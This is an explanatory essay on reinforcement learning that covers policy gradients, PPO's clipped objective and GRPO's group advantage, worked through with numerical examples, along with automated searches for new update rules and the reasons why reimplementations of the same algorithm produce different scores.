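# Designing, reimplementing and spreading reinforcement learning algorithms through open code

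## What does it mean to design, implement or reproduce a reinforcement learning algorithm?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that whatever scored well becomes more likely, all without being shown the right answer. The algorithm is the procedure that determines how the program changes in response to the scores. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and Atari video games, to control robots, and more recently to make language models better at mathematics.

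A good new algorithm can take years to find, but its core often fits in a few dozen lines of code that anyone can download once it is published. Whether implementing an algorithm is easier than designing one depends a good deal on what "implementing" means, since people use the word for anything from calling a finished function to trying to match another group's published score.

### The learning loop

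The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. Its rule for picking actions is the policy, now usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one game, and many methods give later rewards less weight. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course called Spinning Up, defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

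In a toy game, a ball drops on the left of the screen, and the agent can move a paddle left or right. A catch earns 4 points and a miss earns nothing. The untrained policy gives each move a probability of 0.5, so it earns 2 points on average from this position. If the agent goes left and catches the ball, it earns 4 points, which is 2 more than the average. This difference, +2, is the advantage of going left. The advantage of going right is −2. An update then changes the policy network so that left becomes more likely, the agent plays again with the new policy, and the loop repeats.

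A policy gradient method is one way to do the update. The idea, as OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains it, is to make an action more probable if it tends to bring a higher return and less probable if it tends to bring a lower one. The usual formula is

gradient = average of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × A ]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and A is the advantage. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to nudge the network's weights to make that action more likely. Multiplying by A turns the nudge around for bad actions and makes it larger for very good or very bad ones.

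In the toy game, a single weight z sets the probability of going left to 1/(1 + e^−z). At z = 0, this probability is 0.5, and the nudge term is 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. Going left contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and going right contributes −0.5 × −2 = 1, so the agent learns to go left as much from its misses as from its catches. With a step size of 0.1, z rises to 0.1 and the probability of left rises to about 0.525.

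Programmers write very little of this by hand. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are general frameworks for building and training neural networks. The programmer writes down the quantity to maximize, and the framework computes its gradient by automatic differentiation. OpenAI's *Part 3* includes a complete 128-line policy gradient program in PyTorch. The function that holds the learning rule is three lines long, and most of the rest sets up the network, plays the game and stores what happened. The TensorFlow version, in OpenAI's *Extra Material*, is 122 lines long.

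### PPO and the clipped objective

This simple method wastes data. Each update changes the policy, and games that the old policy played are then a poor guide to the new one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several update steps on the same batch of games, and they report that doing so with the plain formula often leads to "destructively large policy updates". An earlier method, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015), dealt with this by capping how far each update may move the policy. It measures the distance with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. TRPO works but is relatively complicated to program. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the 2017 method, drops the cap and changes the objective instead:

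objective = min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A )

The ratio is the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave to it during the game. It starts at 1. The clip function limits it to a fixed range, which is 0.8 to 1.2 when ε = 0.2, the value that Schulman and colleagues suggest.

In the paddle example, suppose several steps on the same batch have raised the probability of left from 0.5 to 0.75, so the ratio is 1.5, and the advantage is still 2. The unclipped term is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the objective is the smaller of the two, 2.4. If the probability of left rises further, the objective stays at 2.4, so the gradient for that sample is zero and training on it no longer raises that probability.

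The minimum is there for the cases in which the policy has moved the wrong way:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Gradient for this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | zero |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | full |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | zero |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | full |

When the policy has made a good action less likely, or a bad one more likely, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the sample can still move the policy back.

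Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further but does not stop it from drifting well outside the range, as UT Austin's lecture note *ppo clipping* explains. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) adds that every ratio equals 1 at the first step on a batch, so that step is the same as it would be without clipping. In its experiments on a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios during training consistently exceeded the limit. To guard against such drift, the Spinning Up version of PPO stops updating on a batch once the average KL divergence passes a threshold, according to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*. Additions like this, which are not in the formula, are one reason why two programs called PPO can behave differently.

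### GRPO and the group advantage

The expected return was easy to work out in the toy game, but it is usually unknown, so PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict it. When the policy is a language model, the situation is a question plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematics problems, gives two reasons for removing the value network. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward.

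The replacement is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, 64 times in *DeepSeekMath*, and the group's average reward stands in for the expected return. For an answer with reward r the advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the answer gets that same advantage. The clipped objective from PPO stays, averaged over tokens and answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, accordingly treats GRPO as a PPO-inspired method with a very similar objective.

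If the model gives four answers and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, so the right answer differs from the mean by 0.75 and each wrong one by −0.25. The squared differences average 0.1875, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of about 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

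Even this formula leaves some decisions to the programmer. The standard deviation has two common versions, one that divides by the number of values and one that divides by that number minus one, and *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which to use. With the second version, the advantages are 1.5 and −0.5. Twinkle's *GRPOAdvantage*, a page of documentation for a training library, works an example with the same four rewards and gets 0.75 and −0.25, because it subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the differences and the standard deviation are zero, and the programmer has to keep the program from dividing zero by zero.

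Dividing by the standard deviation also affects what the model learns. If one answer in 64 is right, the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the division multiplies each reward's difference from the mean by about eight. If half are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the factor is two. Very hard and very easy questions therefore get extra weight. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's library warns of a possible "question-level difficulty bias" and explains how to switch the division off.

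The original GRPO objective also subtracts a KL divergence penalty when the model drifts from a fixed reference model. Some later users drop this penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to call tools while solving mathematics problems, leaves it out but keeps the clip and the group advantage unchanged.

### Settings, seeds and standard tests

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training starts, such as ε or the learning rate. Small changes to it can affect performance. Schulman and colleagues tested three values of ε, using a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result. They got 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with 0.2 and 0.70 with 0.3. With no clipping or penalty, the score was −0.39, though it was negative only because of one of the seven tasks.

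A random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the actions the agent samples. The same program can perform much better or worse with a different seed, so researchers average the results of several seeds. Each score above comes from 21 runs, with three seeds on each of seven tasks.

Those seven tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and belong to one of three families of tests that recur in this literature. The agent controls the joints of a simulated body and, in most tasks, including Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, earns reward for moving forward. The Atari tests use old video games, 49 of them in the PPO paper, and reward the agent with points in the game. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school competition whose answers are whole numbers, so a short program can mark a language model's answers.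 *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training reasoning models, reports AIME scores as the average of 32 passes through the problems, because a single pass is too noisy.

The score on such a test still depends on the measure used. PPO won 30 of the 49 Atari games and ACER won 18 by average reward over all of training, but ACER won 28 and PPO won 19 by average reward over the last 100 episodes.

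### Four tasks that go by similar names

The least demanding task is to call a library function, which a user can do without knowing details of the algorithm such as what a clipped ratio is. An RL library is a package of ready-made algorithms built on a framework. In Spinning Up, PPO is one function with 17 arguments, and the user has to supply only the environment. The other 16 have default values, including a seed of 0 and a clip setting of 0.2. Hugging Face similarly offers a short script for GRPO that loads prompts, defines a reward function and trains a small language model.

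Coding the method from its paper, which is called reimplementation when the coder is not one of the authors, takes a real understanding of the formulas. It can still be quick. Schulman and colleagues describe PPO as a change of a few lines to an ordinary policy gradient program, and the 128-line example makes that believable. It is difficult to check whether the code is correct. A falling loss (the number that the program minimizes) is a good sign in most of machine learning, but not in policy gradient code, where OpenAI warns that the loss can fall while performance collapses. A program with a mistake may run to the end without an error message, and may even learn a little.

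To match the published score, or reproduce the result, means to obtain the same number again within its stated uncertainty. This depends on the data, hyperparameters, seeds, starting model and any undocumented steps, as well as the formula. *DAPO* first ran plain GRPO on an open language model with 32 billion parameters and got 30 points on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model in its work on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so *DAPO* fell 17 points short despite having the GRPO formula and working code. It later reached 50, but with several changes to the method, so strictly speaking it beat the published result without reproducing it.

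Inventing the method is a different sort of work, because there is no published number to aim for. If a new idea scores badly, the idea may be poor, or the code may have a bug, or the learning rate may be wrong, and no earlier result exists that would tell these apart. The inventor must also show that the new method beats older ones that somebody has tuned with equal care. (Inventing a variant that merely runs is easy enough, probably easier than matching a difficult score. The rising order of difficulty holds for methods that turn out to be worth copying.)

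"Implementing is easy" is most naturally a claim about coding a method from its paper, and for the core of PPO or GRPO it looks about right. It cannot be about inventing, which is the hard part that the phrase contrasts with implementing. If it means calling a library, it is true but not very interesting, because someone else has already done the implementing. But a group that wants the capability a paper reports also has to match the paper's score, and the 17-point shortfall on AIME is a reason to doubt that this is easy too.

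## Why is a new algorithm harder to find than to write down?

A programmer who codes PPO from its paper has to produce one program, but a researcher who wanted something like PPO in 2016 had to pick it out of all the update rules that nobody had tried yet. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) had a computer assemble rules from 26 kinds of operation, such as addition, logarithm and maximum, with at most 20 operations per rule. That allows roughly 10^28 sequences of operations, before counting the ways to connect them. Many of these are invalid or amount to the same rule, but nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

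Testing even one candidate rule is slow. A designer can rarely tell from the formula alone whether a rule will train a good agent, so they have to train agents with it, and the result depends on the random seed. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, used a language model to rewrite parts of reinforcement learning programs. They trained one of the resulting programs with three seeds on a task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object, and got returns of 2.9, 2887.3 and 3.9. If they had used only the first seed, they would have had good reason to discard the program.

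Most cases are less dramatic and harder to judge. On the Hopper task, their best program averaged 2,781 over three seeds, against 2,475 for the program it started from. The runs varied so much that the standard error of this 306-point gap is about 750, so the gap is weak evidence of progress. A researcher would need about 70 seeds per program for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error. Li and colleagues estimate that a three-seed test takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), so testing a single candidate with 70 seeds would take roughly 90 to 230 GPU-hours.

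The implementer skips all of this. The difference is a bit like that between trying every combination on a lock, which takes all day, and dialing a known one, which takes seconds. If anything, finding an algorithm is harder than finding the combination, because a lock either opens or stays shut, whereas a good rule with an unlucky seed can look exactly like a bad rule.

### From REINFORCE to GRPO

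REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is close to the policy gradient formula of the previous section:

gradient = average of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × (R − b) ]

Here R is the return and b is a baseline, which can be any number that does not depend on the action. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) explains that subtracting a baseline can make the estimates less scattered without changing their average. In the paddle game, the nudge term was 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, and the returns were 4 and 0. With no baseline, going left contributes 2 and going right 0. With b = 2, both contribute 1. With b = 10, they contribute −3 and 5. The average is 1 in all three cases, but with b = 2 a single game gives the right answer, while with b = 10 the agent needs many games to average out the noise.

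Much of the later history concerns what to use for b in this formula and how far to move the policy once the gradient is known.

Before TRPO (2015), researchers had extended policy gradient theory to neural networks and other function approximators, and had developed cautious ways of updating a policy. TRPO combined these ideas into a cap on how far each update could move the policy. PPO (2017) replaced the cap with clipping, which is easier to program. *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020) draws each algorithm as a diagram of operations, which shows how small the change was. PPO's diagram has one new kind of operation, Clip, and two new constants, 1−ε and 1+ε. The parts that estimate the advantage and train the value network are the same as in the plain policy gradient method.

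GRPO (2024) changed the baseline b from the value network's estimate, which PPO uses, to the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. In language-model training, the value network typically has to fit in memory alongside three other models: the policy, the fixed reference model and a model that scores the answers. In code, the change mostly means deleting the value network and its loss, and adding a line that computes the group advantage.

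The gaps between these publications were 23, two and seven years, but they are only a crude measure of how hard each step was. Nobody spent seven years looking for GRPO, since few people were training language models with PPO in 2017 and so few had the memory problem that GRPO solves. But the baseline had been public since 1992 and the clip since 2017, so anyone could have combined them in an afternoon at any point in those seven years. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) states that people found the existing update rules "manually through years of research". That fits the dates but doesn't show how much work went into any one rule.

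### What a search costs

It is easier to estimate how much work it takes to find a new algorithm when the search is automated, because there is a record of how many candidates the computer tried and on what hardware.

Co-Reyes and colleagues worked with DQN (deep Q-network), a method that estimates the return of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Their search keeps a pool of 300 rules. At each step, it draws 25 at random and changes one operation in the best of them. It then trains agents with the changed rule and adds that rule to the pool, dropping the oldest one. Before any training, the program feeds each new rule ten random inputs. If the outputs match those of an earlier rule, it reuses the old score. By the end, about 70% of proposals were duplicates. Agents trained with the remaining rules first had to learn to balance a pole on a cart, a test that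 eliminated roughly 40% of those rules.

The search ran on 300 CPUs for about 72 hours, or 21,600 CPU-hours, and got through around 20,000 programs. When it started from random rules and trained on two simple tasks, it arrived back at the loss that DQN already uses. When it started from DQN, its final training score was 40% higher, and one run produced a rule called DQNReg:

loss = δ² + 0.1 × Q

Q is the estimated return of the action taken, and δ is the gap between that estimate and its target. The first term is the ordinary DQN loss. The second lowers all the estimates a little, which helps because DQN tends to overestimate. In the Atari game Road Runner, DQNReg scored 65,516, compared with 39,544 for DQN and 35,466 for PPO. However, the scores for the older methods came from earlier papers, and the comparison covered only four games.

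In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched a much narrower space. The PPO objective equals ratio × A minus a penalty for moving too far. The researchers replaced the penalty with a small neural network and kept the rest of the program. To train the network, they made small random changes to its weights, trained agents under each altered version, and shifted the weights toward the versions whose agents did best. They tried 32 versions in each of 672 rounds, or about 21,500 training runs. Four GPUs finished these runs in two days (192 GPU-hours) because the physics simulator, Brax, is very fast.

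That search began near PPO's penalty. Lu and colleagues also tried starting from scratch, on 350 of Google's TPU chips for two days, and got a much worse rule. So the 192 hours cover only the search for an improvement on PPO and exclude the work people did to develop PPO.

Next the researchers plotted the learned penalty, worked out which features mattered, and wrote a formula with the same shape:

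- if A ≥ 0: penalty = relu( x − 2 tanh(x / 2) ), where x = (ratio − 1) × A
- if A < 0: penalty = relu( y − 0.6 tanh(y / 0.6) ), where y = log(ratio) × A

The function relu turns negative numbers into zero. In the paddle game, with an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, PPO no longer raises the action's probability, while the new rule still pushes it up at 79% of full strength, and that push weakens gradually from there. With an advantage of −2 and a ratio of 0.5, PPO doesn't change the probability, while the new rule pushes it back up, so the agent keeps trying actions that look bad for now. Over ten seeds, this two-line rule beat PPO in most of the Brax tasks, although the search used only one of them for training.

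In *disco rl*, the project page for a paper in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a search that left far more open. Their rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network that defines the loss each agent minimizes. The agents also make extra predictions with no meaning fixed in advance, and the rule can use them in any way that helps. Many agents learn at once under the same rule, and the system calculates how a small change to the rule would have altered their performance, then adjusts the rule accordingly. One version, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games, and a later one, Disco103, from 103 games and other tasks. Oh and colleagues report that the method beats or competes with the best existing ones on several benchmarks, including some not used in the search, and that it improves as the training tasks become more numerous and varied.

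Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports that discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores running for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 needed about 34.2 billion steps of play to reach its best rule, equivalent to about 170 agents playing for 200 million steps each, the longest agent lifetime in the search.

Later searches have tried to use less compute. Gaspard kept the DiscoRL procedure but replaced the human-designed games with 16 random neural networks that act as games. After 616 GPU-hours, the learned rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, but plain DQN still beat it on most of them, including all six that people had designed. Li and colleagues instead had a language model edit five components of a working program. Every candidate got a short run with one seed, better ones got longer runs with two, and only five finalists got full training with three. They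 estimate that fully training all 230 candidates would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours, compared with about 87 for the staged version. However, the short first run can eliminate rules that start slowly and finish well. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) moves further from known designs by having language models alter and combine whole update rules while forbidding the standard mechanisms. After another round of hyperparameter tuning, its rules were competitive on several benchmarks.

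| Search | Starting point | Hardware time | What a user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQNReg | DQN | 21,600 CPU-hours | one extra term in the loss |
| Discovered Policy Optimisation | PPO | 192 GPU-hours | a two-line formula |
| The same search from scratch | random network | 16,800 TPU chip-hours | a network that does worse |
| Disco103 | random network | about 123,000 TPU core-hours | a network to download |
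| GREMLIN | random network | 616 GPU-hours | a network that mostly loses to DQN |
| RLDiscover | standard programs | about 87 GPU-hours per search | edited source code |

The hours in different rows are not comparable, since a CPU and a TPU core do very different amounts of work in an hour. They also exclude the time people spent building each search and any earlier searches that failed. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complain of a "severe lack of comparison" in this area, so it is hard to tell which kind of search gives the best results for the resources it uses.

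A new algorithm can take much more work to find than to use. DQNReg adds only one multiplication and one addition to the loss, so training an agent with it is about the same as before, but the search that found it went through 20,000 candidates. The search for Discovered Policy Optimisation took about 21,500 training runs, while using the result requires typing two lines.

DiscoRL is unusual because nobody could write its rule down from a description. The rule consists of a trained network's weights, so copying it is trivial if the inventors release them and nearly impossible otherwise. Google DeepMind released the weights of Disco103 under an open license. Gaspard used them for comparison, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) uses them to study what happens when an agent trained this way has to cooperate with a teammate that is also learning.

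### Proposing a rule and knowing that it works

The hard part may be telling which rules work, rather than coming up with them. A programmer can invent a variant of PPO quickly, and a language model can generate hundreds. Most of the effort described above went into testing the candidates.

Research on baselines offers a good example of how that can go wrong. The baseline in REINFORCE may depend on the situation but not on the action. Several papers proposed baselines that depend on both, because a better-informed baseline should leave less noise. But in the paddle game, a baseline of 4 for left and 0 for right would cancel every return, and the agent would learn nothing. Such methods therefore have to add a correction that keeps the average update accurate. The papers reported much less noise and faster learning.

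Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the noise in the gradient into its parts and measured them. On commonly used benchmarks, the learned action-dependent baselines did not reduce the noise any further than ordinary ones did. They then read the code that accompanied the earlier papers and found that it departed from the published methods in subtle ways, and that these departures explained the gains. So the improvement was real, but it came from something other than the idea in the title. A programmer who copied the code would probably have got the improvement, while one who worked carefully from the paper would probably have missed it. (How much such details matter in general is the subject of the next section.)

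A weak starting point can similarly make new rules look much better than they are. Li and colleagues improved on the starting program in all 26 of their combinations of task and algorithm. For SAC (soft actor-critic), a common method for controlling simulated robots, they ran the search twice on the same nine tasks. The median gain was 20.1% when they started from their own code and 2.6% when they started from stronger open-source code. On HalfCheetah, the search raised their own program's score from 5,094 to 9,054, but the open-source program scored 11,002 before the search changed it. To their credit, they report both sets of results.

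Many of the ideas that worked were also familiar. In 16 of the 17 SAC tasks, the best program had replaced the squared error with a loss that is less sensitive to large errors, such as the standard Huber loss. This counts somewhat in favor of the search, since it can find changes people already know to be useful. But it also suggests that proposing these changes was not what limited progress.

The objection seems right that the work lies in testing. But a new algorithm is still harder to find than to write down, because the designer has to test it and someone copying it usually doesn't. The copier relies on the designer's judgment of the rule, which was wrong in the case of action-dependent baselines.

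### A rule that works in one setting

The verdict may also be correct only for the kind of problem the designer tested the rule on. GRPO is widely used to train language models, but nothing in its formula is specific to language, so De Oliveira and colleagues tried it on five classical control tasks, including CartPole (the pole-balancing task), HalfCheetah and Humanoid. They ran each configuration with ten seeds and a million training steps.

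PPO with its value network clearly beat every version without one on four of the five tasks. The exception was CartPole, which has short episodes. PPO often reached the maximum score of 500 there and then collapsed, perhaps because nobody had tuned it. The versions without a value network did about as well as each other, including those that used GRPO's group average, a running average of past returns, or even a random number drawn to match the spread of the returns.

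HalfCheetah was the worst case. Its episodes never end early, so a bad run lasts as long as a good one. GRPO normally weights early and late rewards equally, and with that setting no version without a value network learned the task. GRPO made progress when each step's reward counted for 90% as much as the one before.

The likely reason is that GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage. With a value network, an algorithm can instead give lower advantages to actions that led to a mistake at step 40 and higher ones to actions that led to a recovery at step 60. Sharing one advantage matters less when a language model answers a mathematics question, because the only reward comes at the end and the model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning starts.

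De Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the test has some limits. In language-model training, a group is several answers to the same question. Here it was a set of episodes from parallel copies of a task, which could start from different positions, so a high return might reflect a lucky start. This may be why groups of eight did better than larger ones, even though larger groups should give a steadier average. The researchers also left most hyperparameters at their default values. A better way of forming groups might narrow the gap to PPO, though it's hard to see how it would help with a stumble at step 40.

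GRPO came seven years after PPO. If someone had proposed it in 2017 and tested it on the usual simulated robots, it would probably have looked worse than PPO, and a sensible researcher would have dropped it. The setting that made it a good idea, reinforcement learning on language models, hardly existed yet. Finding GRPO therefore depended partly on noticing that the value network takes a lot of compute and isn't very useful when training language models, which no search on the old benchmarks would have shown.

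Automated searches have the same weakness. When Co-Reyes and colleagues trained only on CartPole, their search produced the DQN loss without its discount on later rewards, and the discount returned when they added a second task. Lu and colleagues warn that their rule may suit the particular PPO program on which they built it. Disco103 was trained on 103 environments but lost to DQN on four of Gaspard's six human-designed tasks, where the agents were much smaller than those in the original search and trained for only four million steps. One program that Li and colleagues' search developed for the Walker2d task did better than the standard program on only two of eight other tasks. It changed its behavior after fixed numbers of training steps that suited Walker2d.

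## Why do two programs for the same algorithm give different results?

A programmer can copy a formula correctly and still get a very different score, because a working program has to settle many questions that the formula leaves open. Tucker and colleagues ran into this when they traced the gains of action-dependent baselines to undocumented departures in the code. Most of the careful measurements date from 2017 to 2022 and concern simulated robots and Atari games, where researchers could afford to repeat a training run many times. (Language-model training probably has the same problem, given the 17 points by which *DAPO* fell short with plain GRPO.)

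### Three programs for TRPO

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested four methods that other papers often used for comparison: TRPO, PPO, ACKTR and DDPG. ACKTR is a relative of TRPO. DDPG learns to estimate the return of each action and steers the policy toward actions with high estimates. The researchers started from default settings and changed one thing at a time, such as the network size, reward scale or codebase. They gave each setting five runs of two million steps, always with the same five seeds, and scored each run by its average return over the last 100 episodes.

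For the codebase comparison they took three public TRPO programs and gave each a policy network with two layers of 64 units. These are the mean scores with their standard errors:

| TRPO program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code (2015) | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab (2016) | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines (2017) | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

On HalfCheetah, the original code beat rllab by 1,105 points, about 3.2 times the standard error of that gap, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Rllab beat Baselines by 629 points, only about 1.5 times the standard error, which could easily be noise. Baselines came last on HalfCheetah but first on Hopper, though its lead over the original code there is also within the noise. So we can't conclude that one program was right and the others had bugs. But a researcher who wanted a new method to look good on HalfCheetah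 could have added about 1,700 points to its lead over "TRPO" by comparing it with Baselines instead of the original code.

DDPG varied in a similar way. Its three programs scored 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 on HalfCheetah.

The comparison did not hold every setting fixed. The rllab program supports only a linear function for predicting returns, while the others use a neural network, and the programs also train this predictor with different optimizers. In one of the supplementary comparisons, rllab and the original code collected 20,000 steps per batch, against a default of 5,000. Some of the gap therefore comes from visible differences in settings. I suspect few readers of a results table checked for them, since all three programs appear there as "TRPO".

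Even within a single program, ordinary settings had large effects. Changing the activation function (which each unit of the network applies to its input) raised the score of Baselines TRPO on HalfCheetah from 205 to 1,045. With PPO on Hopper, a larger policy network lowered the score from 2,790 to 61. Henderson and colleagues found that the larger network's updates moved the policy about 34 times as far, measured by KL divergence. They suggest that the larger network may need a different learning rate or clip setting, so a programmer who changes only the network could easily conclude that PPO itself doesn't work.

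These settings also varied between published papers. In those that used TRPO as a comparison, its batch size ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 steps.

### Ten runs of one program

Some of the variation comes from the random seed rather than the code. Henderson and colleagues ran a TRPO program ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The average learning curves were clearly separate, as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, gave p = 0.0016.

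The reported p-value is hard to take literally. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided split has a chance of about 0.8%, five times that value. The test covered the whole training curve instead of the final scores, and neighboring points on a curve are not independent, which may have made the p-value too small. The plot is still a good warning, because anyone who saw the two curves labeled as different methods would probably have believed that one was better.

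Seeds matter so much partly because the agent collects its own training data. An image classifier sees the same pictures whatever its seed, but a robot that finds a useful movement by chance early on will repeat it and learn more about it, while another robot may never find it. Two runs of the same program can therefore learn quite different behavior. In the Swimmer task, for example, an agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without learning to swim properly.

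Researchers at the time rarely used enough runs to average this out. Of the seven well-known papers that Henderson and colleagues list, most used three to five runs, the PPO paper used three to nine, and two reported only their best runs. Reporting only the best runs can badly distort a result. The robot-arm program from the previous section averaged about 965 over its three seeds, but its best run scored 2,887.

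### Nine additions to PPO

Engstrom and colleagues wanted to know what in the code was responsible for the differences. They compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's own program and found nine additions that the paper leaves out or barely mentions. They call them "code-level optimizations":

| Addition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | keeps the value network's new estimate near its old one |
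| Reward scaling | divides rewards by a running measure of their spread |
| Orthogonal initialization | sets the starting weights by a special scheme, with a different scale for each layer |
| Learning rate annealing | lowers the learning rate as training goes on |
| Reward clipping | cuts off rewards beyond a limit, usually 5 or 10 |
| Observation normalization | rescales the inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 |
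| Observation clipping | cuts off inputs beyond a limit, usually 10 |
| Tanh activations | puts an S-shaped function between the layers |
| Gradient clipping | shrinks a gradient whose length exceeds 0.5 |

None of these belongs to PPO in particular. A programmer could put them into almost any policy gradient method.

Testing all nine would have taken too much compute, so Engstrom and colleagues tested the first four in the table. Each can be on or off, which gives 16 combinations. They trained agents with every combination on Humanoid and Walker2d, using five seeds and a range of learning rates, then kept the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing all made a clear difference, and the best scores required all three. Value clipping did not seem to help.

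The second experiment in "Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" separated the effect of the additions from that of the clipped objective. It used a version of PPO without the additions (PPO-M) and a version of TRPO with them (TRPO+). Each score came from at least 80 trained agents, far more than usual.

| Program | Update step | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
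| PPO | PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Most of PPO's advantage over TRPO on Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid came from additions that TRPO could have had too, rather than from PPO's clipped objective. PPO beats TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. PPO-M, which keeps the clipped objective but leaves out those additions, trails TRPO by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by only 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid.

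Engstrom and colleagues sum this up with two measures. The "average algorithmic improvement" is the effect of switching between the PPO and TRPO steps, and the "average code-level improvement" is the effect of adding the optimizations. Despite the names, both are maxima. On Walker2d, for instance, switching the step changes the score by 242 points with the additions and by 56 without them, and the measure takes the 242. Real averages are easy to work out from the scores, and they point the same way:

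| Effect on the score | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the step, as published (maximum) | 242 | 99 | 224 |
| Adding the optimizations, as published (maximum) | 557 | 421 | 444 |
| Switching the step (average) | 149 | 73 | 156 |
| Adding the optimizations (average) | 408 | 397 | 288 |

They go too far, though, in writing that the choice of step does not seem to have a significant effect once the additions are held fixed. On Humanoid, TRPO+ scored 1,030 (95% interval 979 to 1,083) and PPO scored 806 (785 to 827), a large difference in favor of the older method. Some of it may come from tuning, because the researchers searched for the best set of additions for TRPO+ but gave PPO the standard set. TRPO+ also had a schedule for changing its cap on policy movement, which does not apply to PPO.

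They also removed the clip and kept the additions. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, so it beat PPO-M on all three tasks and came close to full PPO on two. In the PPO paper, by contrast, the version with no clipping or penalty scored −0.39. The results probably differ because Engstrom and colleagues retuned the other settings after removing the clip. Their best learning rate was five to eight times lower than PPO's. A low learning rate can partly replace the clip, because smaller steps also stop the policy from moving too far.

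### How reward scaling can matter more than the clip

Dividing the rewards by some number can matter more than the idea in the paper's title because it changes the size of each update. In the paddle game from the first section, a catch was worth 4 points, and one update raised the probability of going left from 0.5 to about 0.525. If a catch were worth 400 points, the advantages would be +200 and −200, and the same update would raise z to 10 and the probability of left to 0.99995. The agent would then try going right about once in 22,000 games. Left is correct here, but if an unlucky first batch had favored the wrong side, the agent would almost never have tried the correct one. If a catch were worth 0.04 points, the probability would rise only to 0.50025, and learning would be very slow.

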